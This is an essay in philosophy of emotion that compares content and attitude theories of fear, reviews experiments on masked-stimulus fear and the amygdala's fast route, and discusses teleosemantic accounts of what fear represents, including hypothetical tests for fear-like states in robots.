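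Grzankowski thinks this conclusion is hasty. It is appropriate to carry an umbrella when it is raining, but carrying one does not represent anything as prudent. The example shows that something can be fitting without representing what makes it fitting, but it is less clear that this point applies to fear. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry day is not wrong about the weather unless he also believed it would rain, whereas the postman's fear does seem to misrepresent the dog.

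Rossi and Tappolet (2019), in *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?*, turn this worry into a dilemma. If "correct" means that the fear corresponds to how the dog is, the attitude view is likely to collapse into the perceptual theory. If it means that there is reason to fear the dog, or that one ought to, the view's defenders can no longer claim that danger itself determines whether the fear is correct.

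A related objection is that readiness to avoid a dog looks more like a desire than a belief. A desire to get away can be satisfied, but it is neither correct nor incorrect. Deonna and Teroni (2022), in *Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions*, answer that what matters is whether the attitude responds to evidence. If beliefs formed regardless of evidence, there would be little reason to call them correct when true. They argue that fear and anger respond to evidence of danger and offence. They accept that their view therefore depends on psychological findings. If people in different cultures became hostile for unrelated reasons, only some of which involved offence, then hostility could not be what ties anger to offence.

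They claim that danger can be an attitude's standard of correctness only if the attitude is of a kind that responds to evidence of danger. They are not confusing being correct with being justified. If a reliable colleague wrongly warns a postman that a dog is dangerous, the postman's fear of it is justified but incorrect.

Deonna and Teroni admit that this reply raises a difficulty. If fear is a reaction to evidence of danger, something must register the danger before the fear begins. They consider several ways this could happen, and the least demanding is that the person is aware of ordinary features which, in the circumstances, amount to danger. For the postman, these might be the dog's teeth, its growl and the open gate. But a reaction to teeth and a growl does not obviously count as a reaction to danger. Deonna and Teroni suggest that it might count if the emotion occurs when the danger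 is present and not when it is absent. Whether that is enough depends on what it takes for anything to represent danger.

### Fear against better knowledge

The visitor at the reptile house knows that the viper can't reach her, but she is afraid of it anyway. If her fear were a judgment, she would be contradicting herself, and her position doesn't feel like that. On the perceptual view, whose attraction Milona describes in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, her fear resembles an illusion, in which things go on looking a certain way to someone who knows better. Mitchell can say much the same, since he distinguishes how a thing seems from what a person judges about it. The comparison with an illusion is imperfect, because the visitor may well feel foolish for being afraid, while nobody feels foolish for seeing a straight stick as bent in water.

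On the attitude view she does not contradict herself either, because her stance towards the snake is not a second judgement about it. But her fear does not respond to the best evidence she has, and responding to evidence was supposed to give fear its standard of correctness. Deonna and Teroni can reply that they are describing how fear typically works. One fear that persists against the evidence threatens their view no more than one such belief threatens the connection between belief and truth. We would expect her fear to persist if it is a reaction to the snake's shape and movements, and what she knows about glass has little effect on it.

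### Two emotions about one dog

A growling dog that terrifies the postman might thrill a dog handler. In *Emotional Intentionality and the Attitude-Content Distinction*, Mitchell (2019) points out that the dog's teeth, growling and erratic behaviour are compatible with either emotion, and takes this as a reason to think that each emotion presents the dog as having a different value. Deonna and Teroni draw the opposite conclusion from a similar case, in which Sharon's aloofness angers Jennifer and amuses Franz. They find it natural to say that Jennifer and Franz are reacting differently to the same thing.

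Milona answers that two states can be about the same thing without having the same content. If Cassandra hears an ambulance and Benny sees it, both experiences are of the ambulance, but hers includes sounds and his includes colours. Similarly, the postman's and the handler's states could both be about the dog but differ in whether their content includes its danger. This reply seems fair, but it doesn't settle the case.

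Deonna and Teroni's stronger argument is that representing danger is not enough for fear. A person can wonder whether something is dangerous, or be surprised that it is, without being afraid. Goldie imagined a man at the zoo who calmly thinks that the gorilla in front of him is dangerous. The man has also noticed that its cage is open, but he becomes afraid only a moment later, when he puts the two thoughts together.

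Content theorists can explain what changed in several ways. Milona holds that fear represents its object's danger as present, as perception does, whereas a belief represents something as true. He also mentions the view that fear includes a readiness to act as well as a representation of danger, though few defenders of the perceptual theory accept it. Mitchell, developing Goldie's view, argues that the content itself is new, because the man now experiences the gorilla's danger as something with the power to move him. On his account, no unemotional state could have quite the same content as fear, and we could not fully describe that content without mentioning the feeling. On all three proposals, merely thinking of the gorilla as dangerous is not enough for fear.

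The attitude view has a corresponding weakness. Deonna and Teroni hold that fear of a dog is an experience of the dog as dangerous, but Milona doubts that feeling one's body get ready to flee could be such an experience. The feeling might reliably accompany danger without making danger apparent, and so might cause the postman to run without making it reasonable for him to run. Smith (2014), in *Are Emotions Embodied Evaluative Attitudes?*, also challenges the claim that emotions are a form of bodily awareness. Some of the view's sympathisers would not mind giving up the idea that fear reveals danger. Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, denies that emotions are representational at all, and treats having an emotion as engaging with something in a way that expresses what one cares about.

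Behaviour does not always show which attitude someone has, because a frightened animal may attack just as an angry one does. Deonna and Teroni reply that the difference shows over time. In fear, an attack is a last resort for escaping the threat, whereas in anger, hostility organises the whole episode.

### What to look for in a machine

Grzankowski thinks the philosophical arguments have reached a stalemate, and he proposes an empirical test. The test depends on what a representation is. A gear that drives a watch's minute hand moves with the hand, was designed to do so, and can come loose, but it doesn't seem to represent where the hand is. Desert ants, by contrast, keep track of their distance and direction from the nest. If the nest isn't where it should be, they search in widening loops and stop only when they find it. A good explanation is that the ant has an internal stand-in for home,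 which it can use when home is absent.

If the content view is right, the mind should have a representation of danger, as it does of the dog, that different processes can use even when nothing dangerous is around. If the attitude view is right, the mind has no such representation of danger. It only performs an operation on its representation of the dog, and other processes can't retrieve that operation as information. Grzankowski proposes this test but doesn't carry it out.

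None of these philosophers applies the dispute to machine emotions, so what follows extrapolates from their views. Deonna and Teroni might reject the extrapolation, because they are concerned with how a whole person evaluates a dog. They doubt that the dispute arises for theories that explain emotional evaluation by processes below the level of the whole person, and those are the only processes an engineer can inspect directly.

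Suppose two robots back away from the same dog. The first keeps a record of each thing it tracks and writes a danger score into the dog's record. It uses the score to plan routes and warn other robots, and the score remains in the record the next day, when the dog is gone. The second robot has no danger score. When the dog growls or charges, the robot passes the dog's record to a routine that keeps the camera on the dog, rejects any route that goes near it and gets the wheels ready to reverse. The routine would do the same with the record of an angry swan. On the content view, only the first robot has the right kind of state to be afraid of the dog. On the attitude view, the second could have it too, provided that the routine starts and stops in response to evidence of danger.

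On Mitchell's view, a single state that presents the dog as dangerous could be enough for danger to be part of the fear's content, if the robot can also pick out other dangerous things as alike. The state need not have a separate danger component that the robot can use elsewhere. Finding no such component would therefore count against only some versions of the content view.

For the first robot, a judge should check that the danger score is attached to the dog in particular. A general alarm that rises whenever the dog is near is closer to the uneasy man's mood. The judge could put a dog and a swan in the same yard, change which one is aggressive, and see whether the score moves from one animal's record to the other's while both stay in view.

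The difference between the two robots depends on how they use their states, so a small change in the software could alter it. Suppose an engineer lets the second robot's other systems check whether the avoidance routine is running and rely on the result to decide which animals to warn people about. The routine would then start to stand in for danger. Grzankowski makes a similar point about a puddle of mercury, which does not represent the temperature, though someone could easily use it to do so.

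The lack of a component that represents danger doesn't show that a machine can't be afraid, because on the attitude view fear doesn't need one. Finding such a component doesn't show that the machine is afraid either, because it might only register the danger that Deonna and Teroni say fear reacts to, without fear following. A robot that gives the gorilla a high danger score and then rolls past the open cage without any sign of fear is in much the same position as Goldie's man before he put his two thoughts together.

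## What fear is like below the level of belief

The visitor at the reptile house is afraid of a viper that she knows can't reach her, so whatever produces her fear seems to depend little on what she knows. We need to know how such fear works in people to judge whether a machine could have one like it.

### The affect program

The psychologist Silvan Tomkins proposed that some emotions are built-in packages of responses. Another psychologist, Paul Ekman, developed the idea into a theory of basic emotions, and the philosopher Paul Griffiths has defended a version of it. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, Griffiths describes a man queuing outside a nightclub when someone pokes him sharply in the back. He spins round with a threatening expression, his body prepares for violence and his attention fixes on whoever did it. If he sees that a woman has tripped against him and is smiling apologetically,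 his anger may end almost at once.

According to the theory, such an episode begins in an automatic appraisal mechanism, which compares perceptual information at an early stage of analysis with stored features that have mattered before. A match sets off an affect program, which coordinates the face, the posture and the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate and sweating. The program also turns the senses towards the stimulus and keeps attention there. The man is aware of these results but not of the process that led to them. Ekman and Griffiths think that people in every culture have these brief responses, and that other primates have closely related ones. The mechanism also produces many false alarms, which makes evolutionary sense because an animal loses much less by jumping at a stick than by ignoring a snake.

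The psychologist Richard Lazarus used the term "core relational theme" for the kind of situation each emotion responds to. For fear, the theme is facing an immediate, concrete and overwhelming physical danger. Many psychologists now accept that the brain can assess such themes through low-level appraisal, which uses simple sensory cues and happens before the brain has finished perceiving the stimulus, without passing the information on to other processes. High-level appraisal draws on a person's other beliefs, and she can usually put its results into words. Griffiths points out in *Towards a 'Machiavellian' Theory of Emotional Appraisal* that the two often agree, so the best evidence that they are separate comes from cases where they don't.

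### Fear of pictures nobody could identify

The philosopher Robert Solomon wrote that a person who is demonstrably ignorant of certain facts cannot have certain emotions. Öhman and Soares (1994), in *Unconscious anxiety*, tested something close to this by showing people pictures too briefly for them to recognise. Some participants feared snakes, some feared spiders and some feared neither, and all saw pictures of snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms. The textbook chapter *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress* describes two conditions. In the masked condition, each picture appeared for 30 milliseconds before a pattern with no object in it covered it for 100 milliseconds. In the unmasked condition, the picture stayed up for 130 milliseconds. Participants saw each kind of picture eight times in each condition, while the experimenters measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat.

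People who feared snakes responded strongly to masked snakes, averaging about 0.33 on the study's scale, compared with about 0.05 for people who feared neither animal. The result for spiders was less clear, because people who feared spiders averaged about 0.25 for masked spiders but also about 0.2 for masked mushrooms, although the chapter reports no difference between the groups in how they responded to mushrooms. The fearful participants also said masked pictures of the animal they feared made them feel worse, more aroused and less in control.

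This evidence depends on how well the masks worked. *Masking the face* (Esteves and Öhman, 1993) reports four experiments in which a neutral face followed a very brief emotional one. Whether people recognised the emotional expression depended mainly on how soon the neutral face appeared after it. *Minimum presentation time for masked facial expression discrimination* (2008) reports that most participants did better than chance with expressions shown for 20 milliseconds, so masking in some earlier studies may have been incomplete. Öhman and Soares had confirmed in a separate experiment that people could not identify their masked pictures even when forced to guess. Most participants in the main experiment couldn't identify them either, but a few may have glimpsed a snake.

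Whether participants glimpsed the masked pictures matters less for deciding if fear needs a belief than for deciding if fear can be unconscious. No participant had any reason to think that a picture could hurt her, and people who feared snakes responded to the unmasked pictures too.

Öhman and Soares studied fears that people already had. It is more doubtful whether people can acquire a fear without awareness. Griffiths cites *Masking the face* as evidence that people can be conditioned to fear masked angry faces, but that study measured recognition. *Nonconscious associative learning* (1994) is a better source. It reports that people learned to respond to masked angry faces while unaware of the faces and of what followed them. According to *Preparedness and preattentive associative learning*, people learned this way with angry faces, snakes and spiders but not with happy faces, flowers or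 mushrooms.

Later work has made these results look less secure. *Emotional Appraisal is not Memory*, a paper that criticises Griffiths, mentions a systematic review that found no convincing evidence of fear conditioning in people who hadn't noticed what predicted the unpleasant event. Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, compared 50 people who had noticed such a predictor with 31 who hadn't, and found that brain responses depended on this awareness. Whether fear conditioning requires awareness may depend on how it is measured. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* reports that people must consciously tell the threatening stimulus from the safe one to show learned changes in skin conductance, but not to show learned changes in startle.

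### The fast route to the amygdala

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, working mainly with rats, found pathways that could explain how fear can precede thought. Signals from the senses pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. A "low road" runs directly from there to the amygdala, a structure important for detecting danger, and carries crude information quickly. A slower "high road" reaches the amygdala through the sensory areas of the cortex, which identify the stimulus in more detail. The amygdala also receives signals from regions involved in memory and context, so a complex situation can be frightening even if no single sight or sound in it is.

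LeDoux's original work was on sounds, but researchers have only recently found good evidence of the same auditory route in humans. Kosteletou-Kassotaki, Cinca-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *A Direct Auditory Subcortical Route to the Amygdala Associated with Fear*, used brain scans of 200 people to trace a tract that reaches the amygdala through the auditory part of the thalamus. Its fibres were denser in people who described themselves as more fearful. The main route to the auditory cortex showed no such association.

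In *An auditory "low road" for threat processing in humans*, Cinca-Tomás, Kosteletou-Kassotaki and colleagues (2026) taught 28 people that an unpleasant noise often followed one voice and never followed another. When the voices fluctuated rapidly in loudness, as screams do, the brain's response to the threatening voice increased between 30 and 78 milliseconds after the voice began. A follow-up analysis found an early increase for the safe rapidly fluctuating voice too, so some of the effect may have been general alertness. In a second group, people with a denser direct tract on the right side of the brain had a stronger amygdala response to the rapidly fluctuating threatening voice. This fits LeDoux's account, though a correlation can't show that the signal took that route.

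The case for a fast visual route in humans is more contested. Garrido, Barnes and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Evidence for a Dual Route to Amygdala*, recorded brain activity while people heard tones and saw emotional faces. A model with both a cortical route and a direct subcortical one explained the recordings better than a model with only the cortical route, and the direct route mattered most early on. But *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* argues that categorising real objects takes computations that nobody has found in a subcortical pathway. *The Language, Tone and Prosody of Emotions* describes a further challenge from Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs, who cite a patient who could still process fearful faces normally despite damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. *A multi-pathway hypothesis for human visual fear signaling* proposes several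 parallel pathways instead of two.

Whichever side is right, fear may still be independent of belief, since much of what the cortex does doesn't involve belief. In *Masked fear words produce increased SCRs* (2000), 41 people with a phobia of spiders saw masked words instead of pictures, and threatening words still raised their skin conductance. Öhman had suggested that a detector for simple physical features explained the response to masked pictures. The word "spider" doesn't look like a spider, so this appraisal must have used something the participants had learned, and probably the cortex as well. Low-level appraisal is therefore better defined by its isolation from belief than by its location in the brain.

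### Blindfright and its missing target

Scarantino (2010), in *Insights and Blindspots of the Cognitivist Theory of Emotions*, argues that findings like these reveal a form of fear he calls blindfright. The name comes from blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can guess the colour or position of things they say they can't see. In blindfright, something in front of a person's eyes activates her fear system, but she can't report what it was even when she has to guess. Besides the masking experiments, Scarantino cites patients with this kind of brain damage. One patient, who was blind on both sides and did not even turn towards new objects when asked to, still learned a fear response to a picture of an aeroplane, measured as a stronger startle.

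Scarantino argues that this can count as fear even if the person feels nothing, because most leading theories now allow for emotions without feeling. He also points out that the participants with phobias did report feelings. He says he knows of no data on how people with blindfright behave, but predicts that they would turn towards the stimulus and might begin to freeze.

It is harder to say whether blindfright has a target. Scarantino writes that people can become afraid of a stimulus without being aware of seeing it. The experiments show that the snake caused the fear, but a cause need not be a target, as the drunk man's annoyance at his companion shows. As far as the participant can tell, she is in much the same position as the postman who felt uneasy all morning, because her body is ready for a threat and she doesn't know what the threat is.

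Even so, there is some evidence for a target. People who feared snakes responded more to masked snakes than to masked spiders, so something in their brains must have distinguished the two animals. That could be enough for what DeLancey calls a concretum, even if the participant can't report it. The amygdala seems less discriminating. Carlsson, Petersson and colleagues (2004), in *Fear and the Amygdala*, found that when people with phobias weren't aware of the pictures, it responded both to the animal they feared and to other commonly feared animals, such as spiders for people with a snake phobia. The feared animal produced an additional response only when they had longer to process the pictures.

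Registering what kind of animal is present is different from fearing a particular one. If the participant feared that particular snake, we would expect her fear to affect where she looks and what she backs away from, which skin conductance can't show. An experimenter could test for this effect by presenting a masked image of a snake on the left or the right and watching which way people turn.

Siegel, Anderson and Han (2011) did measure behaviour, but only later. After very brief exposure to pictures of spiders, people with a phobia avoided a tarantula less than before, though they felt just as distressed. The pictures changed how they behaved towards spiders, but we can't infer from this whether they had feared the spiders in the pictures. For now, blindfright is good evidence that fear can occur without belief, but only weak evidence that such fear has a target. Scarantino's account could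 still hold if blindfright turned out to have no target, because he leaves open whether some emotions lack one.

### Whether fear has a fixed signature

Blindfright lacks many of the usual parts of fear, which is another reason to deny that it is fear. Scarantino answers that such gaps are normal. He quotes the psychologist Peter Lang, who wrote that behavioural and physiological measures of emotion "often bear little relationship to each other", and that neither closely matches what people say they feel. Blindfright also resembles one recognised stage of fear in animals. In Michael Fanselow's scheme, an animal that has noticed a predator freezes, startles easily and has a slower heartbeat. If the predator attacks, its heart races and it fights or flees.

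This defence helps the case for blindfright but is a problem for affect program theory, which was supposed to explain why the parts of an emotion occur together. Defenders of the theory can say that there are several fear programs, one for each stage of an attack. But then it is no longer obvious what makes them all fear programs, other than that they deal with danger.

Constructionists go further and deny that the brain has a dedicated fear circuit. According to Lisa Feldman Barrett, the best-known of them, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body, which people experience as more or less pleasant and more or less agitated. They are afraid when the brain interprets that state using a concept of fear, learned from experience and culture. On this view, a participant whose palms sweat after she is shown a masked picture of a snake is agitated, but she is not afraid unless her brain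 has also categorised her state as fear. LeDoux himself now holds similar views, and speaks of "survival circuits" where others would speak of emotions.

If Barrett is right, neither a mouse nor a machine could be afraid without a concept of fear. But she still has to explain why people's reactions to pictures they can't identify depend on which animal they already feared. She could say that the brain predicts and categorises unconsciously. She and the affect program theorists would then disagree about how much the process depends on learning and conceptual knowledge, and about when to call the result fear. But they could agree that the process doesn't require the person to form a belief first.

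### Why low-level appraisal is not belief

Griffiths thinks it is misleading to call this process belief or judgement, even when it goes right. He imagines a footballer who loses the ball when an opponent grabs his shirt, and who turns angrily on the man. In Lazarus's terms, the footballer is responding to "a demeaning offence against me and mine". If he merely believed that he had suffered such an offence, his next action would depend on whether he wanted, say, to take revenge, alert the referee or get on with the game. But whatever he wants, his low-level appraisal turns him towards the opponent, puts an angry expression on his face and gets his body ready to attack.

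The appraisal therefore both represents how things are and directs what to do about it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan had suggested that simple organisms have states like this, which she calls pushmi-pullyu representations. Griffiths uses the term "action-oriented representation". The footballer may still not act on the appraisal, because it only prepares him for action, and other processes can hold the action back.

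Scarantino uses the same idea to explain when fear succeeds. A belief succeeds if it is true, and a desire succeeds if the world comes to match it. On his account, fear succeeds only if there is danger and the fear leads the person to avoid it. Fear fails both for a postman who runs from a harmless shih tzu and for one who faints in front of a savage dog, though only the first is mistaken about the dog.

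Griffiths's other main argument is about inference. Someone who finds a cockroach in her drink is still disgusted even if she knows it has been completely sterilised. The appraisal behind her disgust doesn't have access to most of what she knows, and she can't combine whatever it represents with her other beliefs to draw the conclusions that should follow. She also can't inspect the steps that produced the disgust, because only the result reaches the rest of her mind. Those steps would make poor reasoning. A poke in the back doesn't imply that anyone has insulted the man outside the nightclub, but his anger mechanism reliably registers it as an insult, because doing so tends to help creatures survive.

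People with flattened affect seem to have the opposite problem. They can work out what a situation means for them, but the usual bodily changes don't follow. Griffiths infers that only low-level appraisal is directly connected to the body's rapid responses. If so, a system could evaluate danger correctly and in detail and still lack the rapid response that occurs in both the footballer's anger and the reptile house visitor's fear.

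Griffiths also thinks that low-level appraisal represents things too coarsely for us to put its content into words. When a crow takes cover from a hawk, we might say that it has detected an aerial predator, or a dark thing overhead of a certain size moving in a certain way. He thinks both descriptions are partly right, but neither is literally what the crow thinks, because the crow's state doesn't draw the distinctions our words do. The same goes for low-level appraisal in adult humans. Gareth Evans held that nobody has a concept unless they can combine it freely with their other concepts. Low-level appraisal doesn't allow this, so Griffiths calls it subconceptual. On his view, "I am facing danger" describes what the appraisal tracks in the environment, not how the appraisal represents it. He also doubts that a shared evolutionary function could give low-level and high-level appraisals the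 same content.

All this is a good argument against treating low-level fear as belief, but it doesn't show that the fear is directed at a thing rather than a proposition. A smoke detector's beep also plays little role in inference, yet it can be true or false. DeLancey's view that a person can simply be afraid of a snake also requires that the appraisal pick out the snake.

### Nussbaum's Sandra

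Nussbaum has a broad notion of judgement and would say that these states are judgements too. Scarantino recounts her example of a woman called Sandra, who was terrified by a dog as a child. Sandra has since learned that dogs are no danger to her, but she is still afraid of them. Nussbaum thinks Sandra has two contradictory beliefs, as people often do. Nussbaum asks for "a flexible notion of intentionality" so that her account covers animals as well as people.

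Griffiths finds much of this compelling, but he points out that levels of appraisal differ within one person as well as between species. If Sandra had two ordinary beliefs that contradicted each other, noticing this should put some pressure on her to give one up. But noticing this may have no effect on her fear. To explain why, we need to know how the parts of her mind are connected, which we can't learn from the contents of her two beliefs.

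Scarantino shares the worry that such a broad notion of judgment makes the judgment theory trivially true. He adds that Nussbaum and Solomon have no account of judgment independent of emotion, so no one could discover an emotion that wasn't a judgment. Even if Nussbaum calls both states judgments, one that changes when Sandra learns about dogs still differs from one that doesn't. Anyone who applied her view to a robot would have to ask which kind the robot had.

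### Salt, levers and the fear of flying

Griffiths sharply distinguishes basic emotions from complex ones, such as the guilt of someone who reflects on a failing marriage. *Emotional Appraisal is not Memory* argues that this distinction depends on a mistake about learning. Griffiths had assumed that the automatic appraisal mechanism has a separate memory for things that deserve an emotional response, and that a person's other knowledge can't update it. On this view, Pavlovian conditioning adds a new trigger to that memory, as when a rat that hears a tone before each shock learns to freeze at the tone.

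A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge suggests that some Pavlovian learning stores what a cue predicts, rather than just a response to it. They taught rats that one lever and sound meant a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, and that another pair meant sugar. The rats learned to avoid the salt lever and approach the sugar lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that sharply lowered the salt in their bodies and presented the salt lever again, without any salt water. The rats immediately approached it as eagerly as they had approached the sugar lever. If they had simply stored "avoid this lever", they would have needed new experience to change their behaviour. They seem instead to have learned that the lever predicts salt, whose value to them had changed with the state of their bodies.

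If fear can work in this way, a creature learns what to expect, and its appraisal then responds to the expected outcome. The predictors could be as complicated as the creature can represent. A shaking aeroplane cabin could frighten a passenger through the same kind of process as a snake, which would leave less reason to put fear of flying and fear of snakes in different categories. This would also help DeLancey count fear of an exam and fear of a snake as one type of emotion.

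But the experiment was about appetite and disgust, and the paper extends the result to fear mainly because such learning would have been useful. An animal that could learn how the signs of a big cat differ between the waterside and long grass would miss fewer cats. The proposal also keeps a second, simpler kind of Pavlovian learning, and an appraisal step that thought can't influence directly. So it weakens Griffiths's contrast between kinds of emotion more than his claim that the appraisal is not a belief. The visitor's knowledge of glass might affect her fear by changing what she expects, but it may not.

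### How to recognise such a state

One sign of low-level fear is speed. In *Fear appears fast*, Globisch, Hamm and colleagues showed pictures of snakes and spiders to 38 people who strongly feared animals and 48 who didn't. In the fearful group, the startle reflex became stronger from 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. *In the Blink of an Eye* describes a similar effect after 100 milliseconds in people who had learned to expect an unpleasant noise. But speed alone is weak evidence, because people can judge in an instant that it is wrong to set someone on fire, and a computer may do everything quickly. The relevant test is whether the response begins before the system's own fuller evaluation has finished.

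A second sign is insulation from belief. To test a robot that avoids a dog, an engineer could give it good evidence that the dog is harmless and check that it uses this information elsewhere, such as when it advises people about the dog. The engineer could then see whether the robot still gets ready to back away. Checking that it uses the information matters because a robot that can't represent the dog as harmless would also keep avoiding it, but that would show only that it hadn't learned the dog was harmless. The insulation doesn't have to be complete. The rats' responses to the lever changed as soon as their bodies needed salt.

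The third sign is a fixed link to action. The engineer could change the robot's goals, perhaps by rewarding it for standing next to the dog, and see whether the dog still triggers the same preparations. If the preparations disappear once they no longer serve the robot's goals, they probably came from something like a belief combined with a desire. If they continue while another process holds the robot in place, its state is more like the footballer's.

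A reaction can show all three signs and still not be fear. A person's startle at a loud bang is fast, hard to talk him out of and closely tied to a particular movement, but Ekman and his colleagues don't count it as an emotion because it is too much like a reflex. A robot that jerks backwards whenever something touches its bumper has only this kind of reaction. It would be a better candidate for fear if a growl, bared teeth and a sudden lunge each set off the same coordinated changes in its attention, posture and readiness to move.

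## What makes a gut-level state stand for danger

A thin, coiled shape set off the visitor's fear at the reptile house, and much of what she feels is her own heartbeat. It is still natural to say that her fear represents danger, but anyone who says so has to explain why it doesn't represent the shape or the heartbeat instead. The best-developed explanations come from teleosemantics, which explains a state's content by its function.

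### The frog and the fly

Philosophers often test these theories with the example of a frog. When a fly passes, something in the frog's visual system responds, and the frog shoots out its tongue. It also snaps at pellets from an air gun. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake only if the frog's visual state stands for something that a pellet is not, such as a fly.

On Dretske's version of teleosemantics, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. Prinz adopts this version and says that a representation is "set up to be set off" by what it represents. The thing must reliably cause the state, and evolution or learning must have put the state in place to detect it. Pellets set off the frog's state as reliably as flies do, but the frog's ancestors never encountered pellets, so natural selection can't have favoured the state for detecting them.

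Ruth Millikan starts with the mechanisms that use the state. In the frog, these launch the tongue and digest what it catches. The state's content is whatever had to be true for their response to help the frog's ancestors survive, and what had to be true is that there was food where the tongue landed. On her account, the state therefore represents food at that place, and it is false if an inedible pellet is there instead.

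Both versions allow for error, but neither clearly settles what the state stands for. The flies that the frog's ancestors ate were small, dark, moving specks as well as food, so a mechanism that detected one of these usually detected the others. The difference matters when a frog snaps at a pellet, which is a small, dark, moving speck but not food. If the state represents only small, dark, moving specks, the frog has made no mistake.

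Prinz thinks the theory can rule out some candidates for what the frog's state represents. It doesn't represent food in general, because crawling insects also nourish frogs and may set off a different detector. To decide between flies and specks, he borrows from Millikan. The frog responds by eating, and flies have a special connection with eating that specks lack. He accepts that some ambiguity may remain, especially in frogs.

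Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones, in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, side with critics of Millikan who say that a frog represents its target as a speck rather than as food. A frog will keep snapping at pellets indefinitely if they look right, so we can explain everything it does by saying it represents a speck. They compare the frog to a five-year-old who chooses ice cream over broccoli. We can explain her choice by saying she remembers ice cream as sweet. It would be odd to say she remembers it as full of concentrated nutrients, even if that is why her ancestors evolved a taste for sweet things. If she wanted nutrients, we would expect her to turn down artificially sweetened food.

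The visitor's fear raises the same problem. If it represents only a snake-like shape, it is accurate, since there is one behind the glass. It would also be accurate if she were looking at a rubber snake. Gut-level fear can be wrong about danger only if it represents danger.

### From a racing heart to danger

Prinz agrees with William James that fear is a perception of changes in the body. Seeing a snake changes a person's heartbeat, breathing and muscle tension, and her fear is the brain state that responds to these changes. Her body causes that state directly, and the danger causes it indirectly.

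In Prinz's terms, the fear "registers" the bodily changes, which means only that they reliably cause it. To represent those changes, the fear would also need to have the function of detecting them. His example is a visual state that may register a sudden change in brightness but represent the edge of an object.

Prinz gives several reasons to think that fear has the function of detecting danger. An animal gains little from knowing that its blood vessels have narrowed, and it would make no sense to run away because one's heart was racing. Emotions also seem to help people make decisions. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes who had normal memory and intelligence but made disastrous choices, and he thinks they couldn't anticipate how the results would make them feel. Prinz finds this plausible, but points out that if emotions represented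 only the body, it would be hard to see why people would become reckless when they couldn't predict changes in their blood vessels. Lastly, a state that tracked danger would help an animal survive even if it didn't track the body, but a state that tracked bodily changes unrelated to the animal's welfare would not.

Prinz calls a state of this kind an embodied appraisal. It resembles an ordinary concept of dogs. People apply that concept by looking for fur and listening for barks, but an animal is a dog because of its genome or ancestry. Prinz calls the fur and barking the concept's nominal content and the genome its real content. The nominal content of fear is a pattern of bodily changes, and its real content is danger.

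Lazarus took each of his core relational themes to summarise the judgements that lead to an emotion. Prinz instead thinks the themes describe what emotions represent, but not how emotions are built or what comes before them. Like the beep of the smoke detector in his example, a simple bodily feeling could stand for an immediate and overwhelming physical danger without having a part that means "overwhelming".

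For this to work, fear must have a bodily pattern of its own. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected in 1927 that fear, rage, chilliness and fever all affect the internal organs in similar ways. Prinz answers with a 1990 experiment by Levenson, Ekman and Friesen, who asked people to make the facial expressions typical of six emotions. Heart rate rose more with anger, fear and sadness than with disgust, and finger temperature rose more with anger than with fear. No single measurement identified an emotion, but the combinations differed. Prinz admits that posed expressions may produce only weak emotions and that the study covered only six. He also doesn't expect every episode of fear to look the same. He thinks the brain stores a set of typical bodily signs for each emotion and that enough of them will trigger the emotion, so an animal that freezes and one that runs can both be afraid.

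The evidence is mixed on whether people need signals from the body to feel afraid. In 1966, George Hohmann found that people with spinal cord injuries reported weaker emotions, particularly if the injury was high on the spine. In 1988, Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher found that people with such injuries had intense emotions and rated their fear higher than control groups did. Prinz can accept either result, because he agrees with Damasio that the brain can enter the state a bodily change would cause without that change happening. But the more often the brain does this, the less his theory depends on actual changes in the body, such as a racing heart.

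On Prinz's account, the postman's fear represents danger but not the dog. Prinz's example is a person who is sad about a child's death. One of her states represents the death, another (the sadness) represents a loss, and together they mean something like "a child has died, and what a loss!" The gut-level state by itself has a formal object but no target; it gets its target from the state it is attached to. When Prinz introduces this idea, he says that the sadness is about the death in the sense that the death caused it. But causation can't be enough, since drink can cause a man's annoyance without being what he is annoyed at.

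### Counting false alarms

Prinz's account requires danger to set off fear reliably, but Tappolet doubts that it does. According to Goffin's *Better Scared Than Sorry* (2023), Tappolet objects that emotions misfire more often than not, so we should stop thinking of them as reliable signs of anything. A simple calculation shows how a detector could misfire that often and still be worth having.

Suppose an animal meets 10,000 situations, 1 in 100 of them dangerous. Its detector catches 95% of the dangers and misfires in 10% of the safe situations. This gives 95 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are true. Suppose also that missing a danger does the animal 1,000 units of harm, a needless flight does 5, and a successful escape does none. The table compares four ways of behaving, including one that uses a stricter detector, which catches 70% of dangers but misfires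 in only 1% of safe situations.

| What the animal does | Dangers missed | Needless flights | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flees | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Always flees | 0 | 9,900 | 49,500 |
| Flees at every alarm | 5 | 990 | 9,950 |
| Flees at every alarm from the stricter detector | 30 | 99 | 30,495 |

About 41% of the stricter detector's alarms are true, but relying on it leads to roughly three times as much loss. Given the losses assumed here, fleeing is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.5%. An average situation is riskier than that, so an animal with no detector would do better to run from everything. With the detector, an animal can recognize when it is safe to stay, because the chance of danger when there is no alarm is only about 1 in 1,800. The result depends on needless flights causing little loss. If each one caused a loss of more than about 96, fleeing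 at every alarm would be worse than ignoring them all.

Goffin's reply to Tappolet relies on a similar contrast between two kinds of reliability. Many mental states balance detecting what is there against avoiding false alarms. Fear and disgust serve only to detect what is there, and can do that reliably even if most of their alarms are false. Goffin doesn't intend the reply to cover every emotion, since joy, for instance, doesn't seem to produce false alarms in this way.

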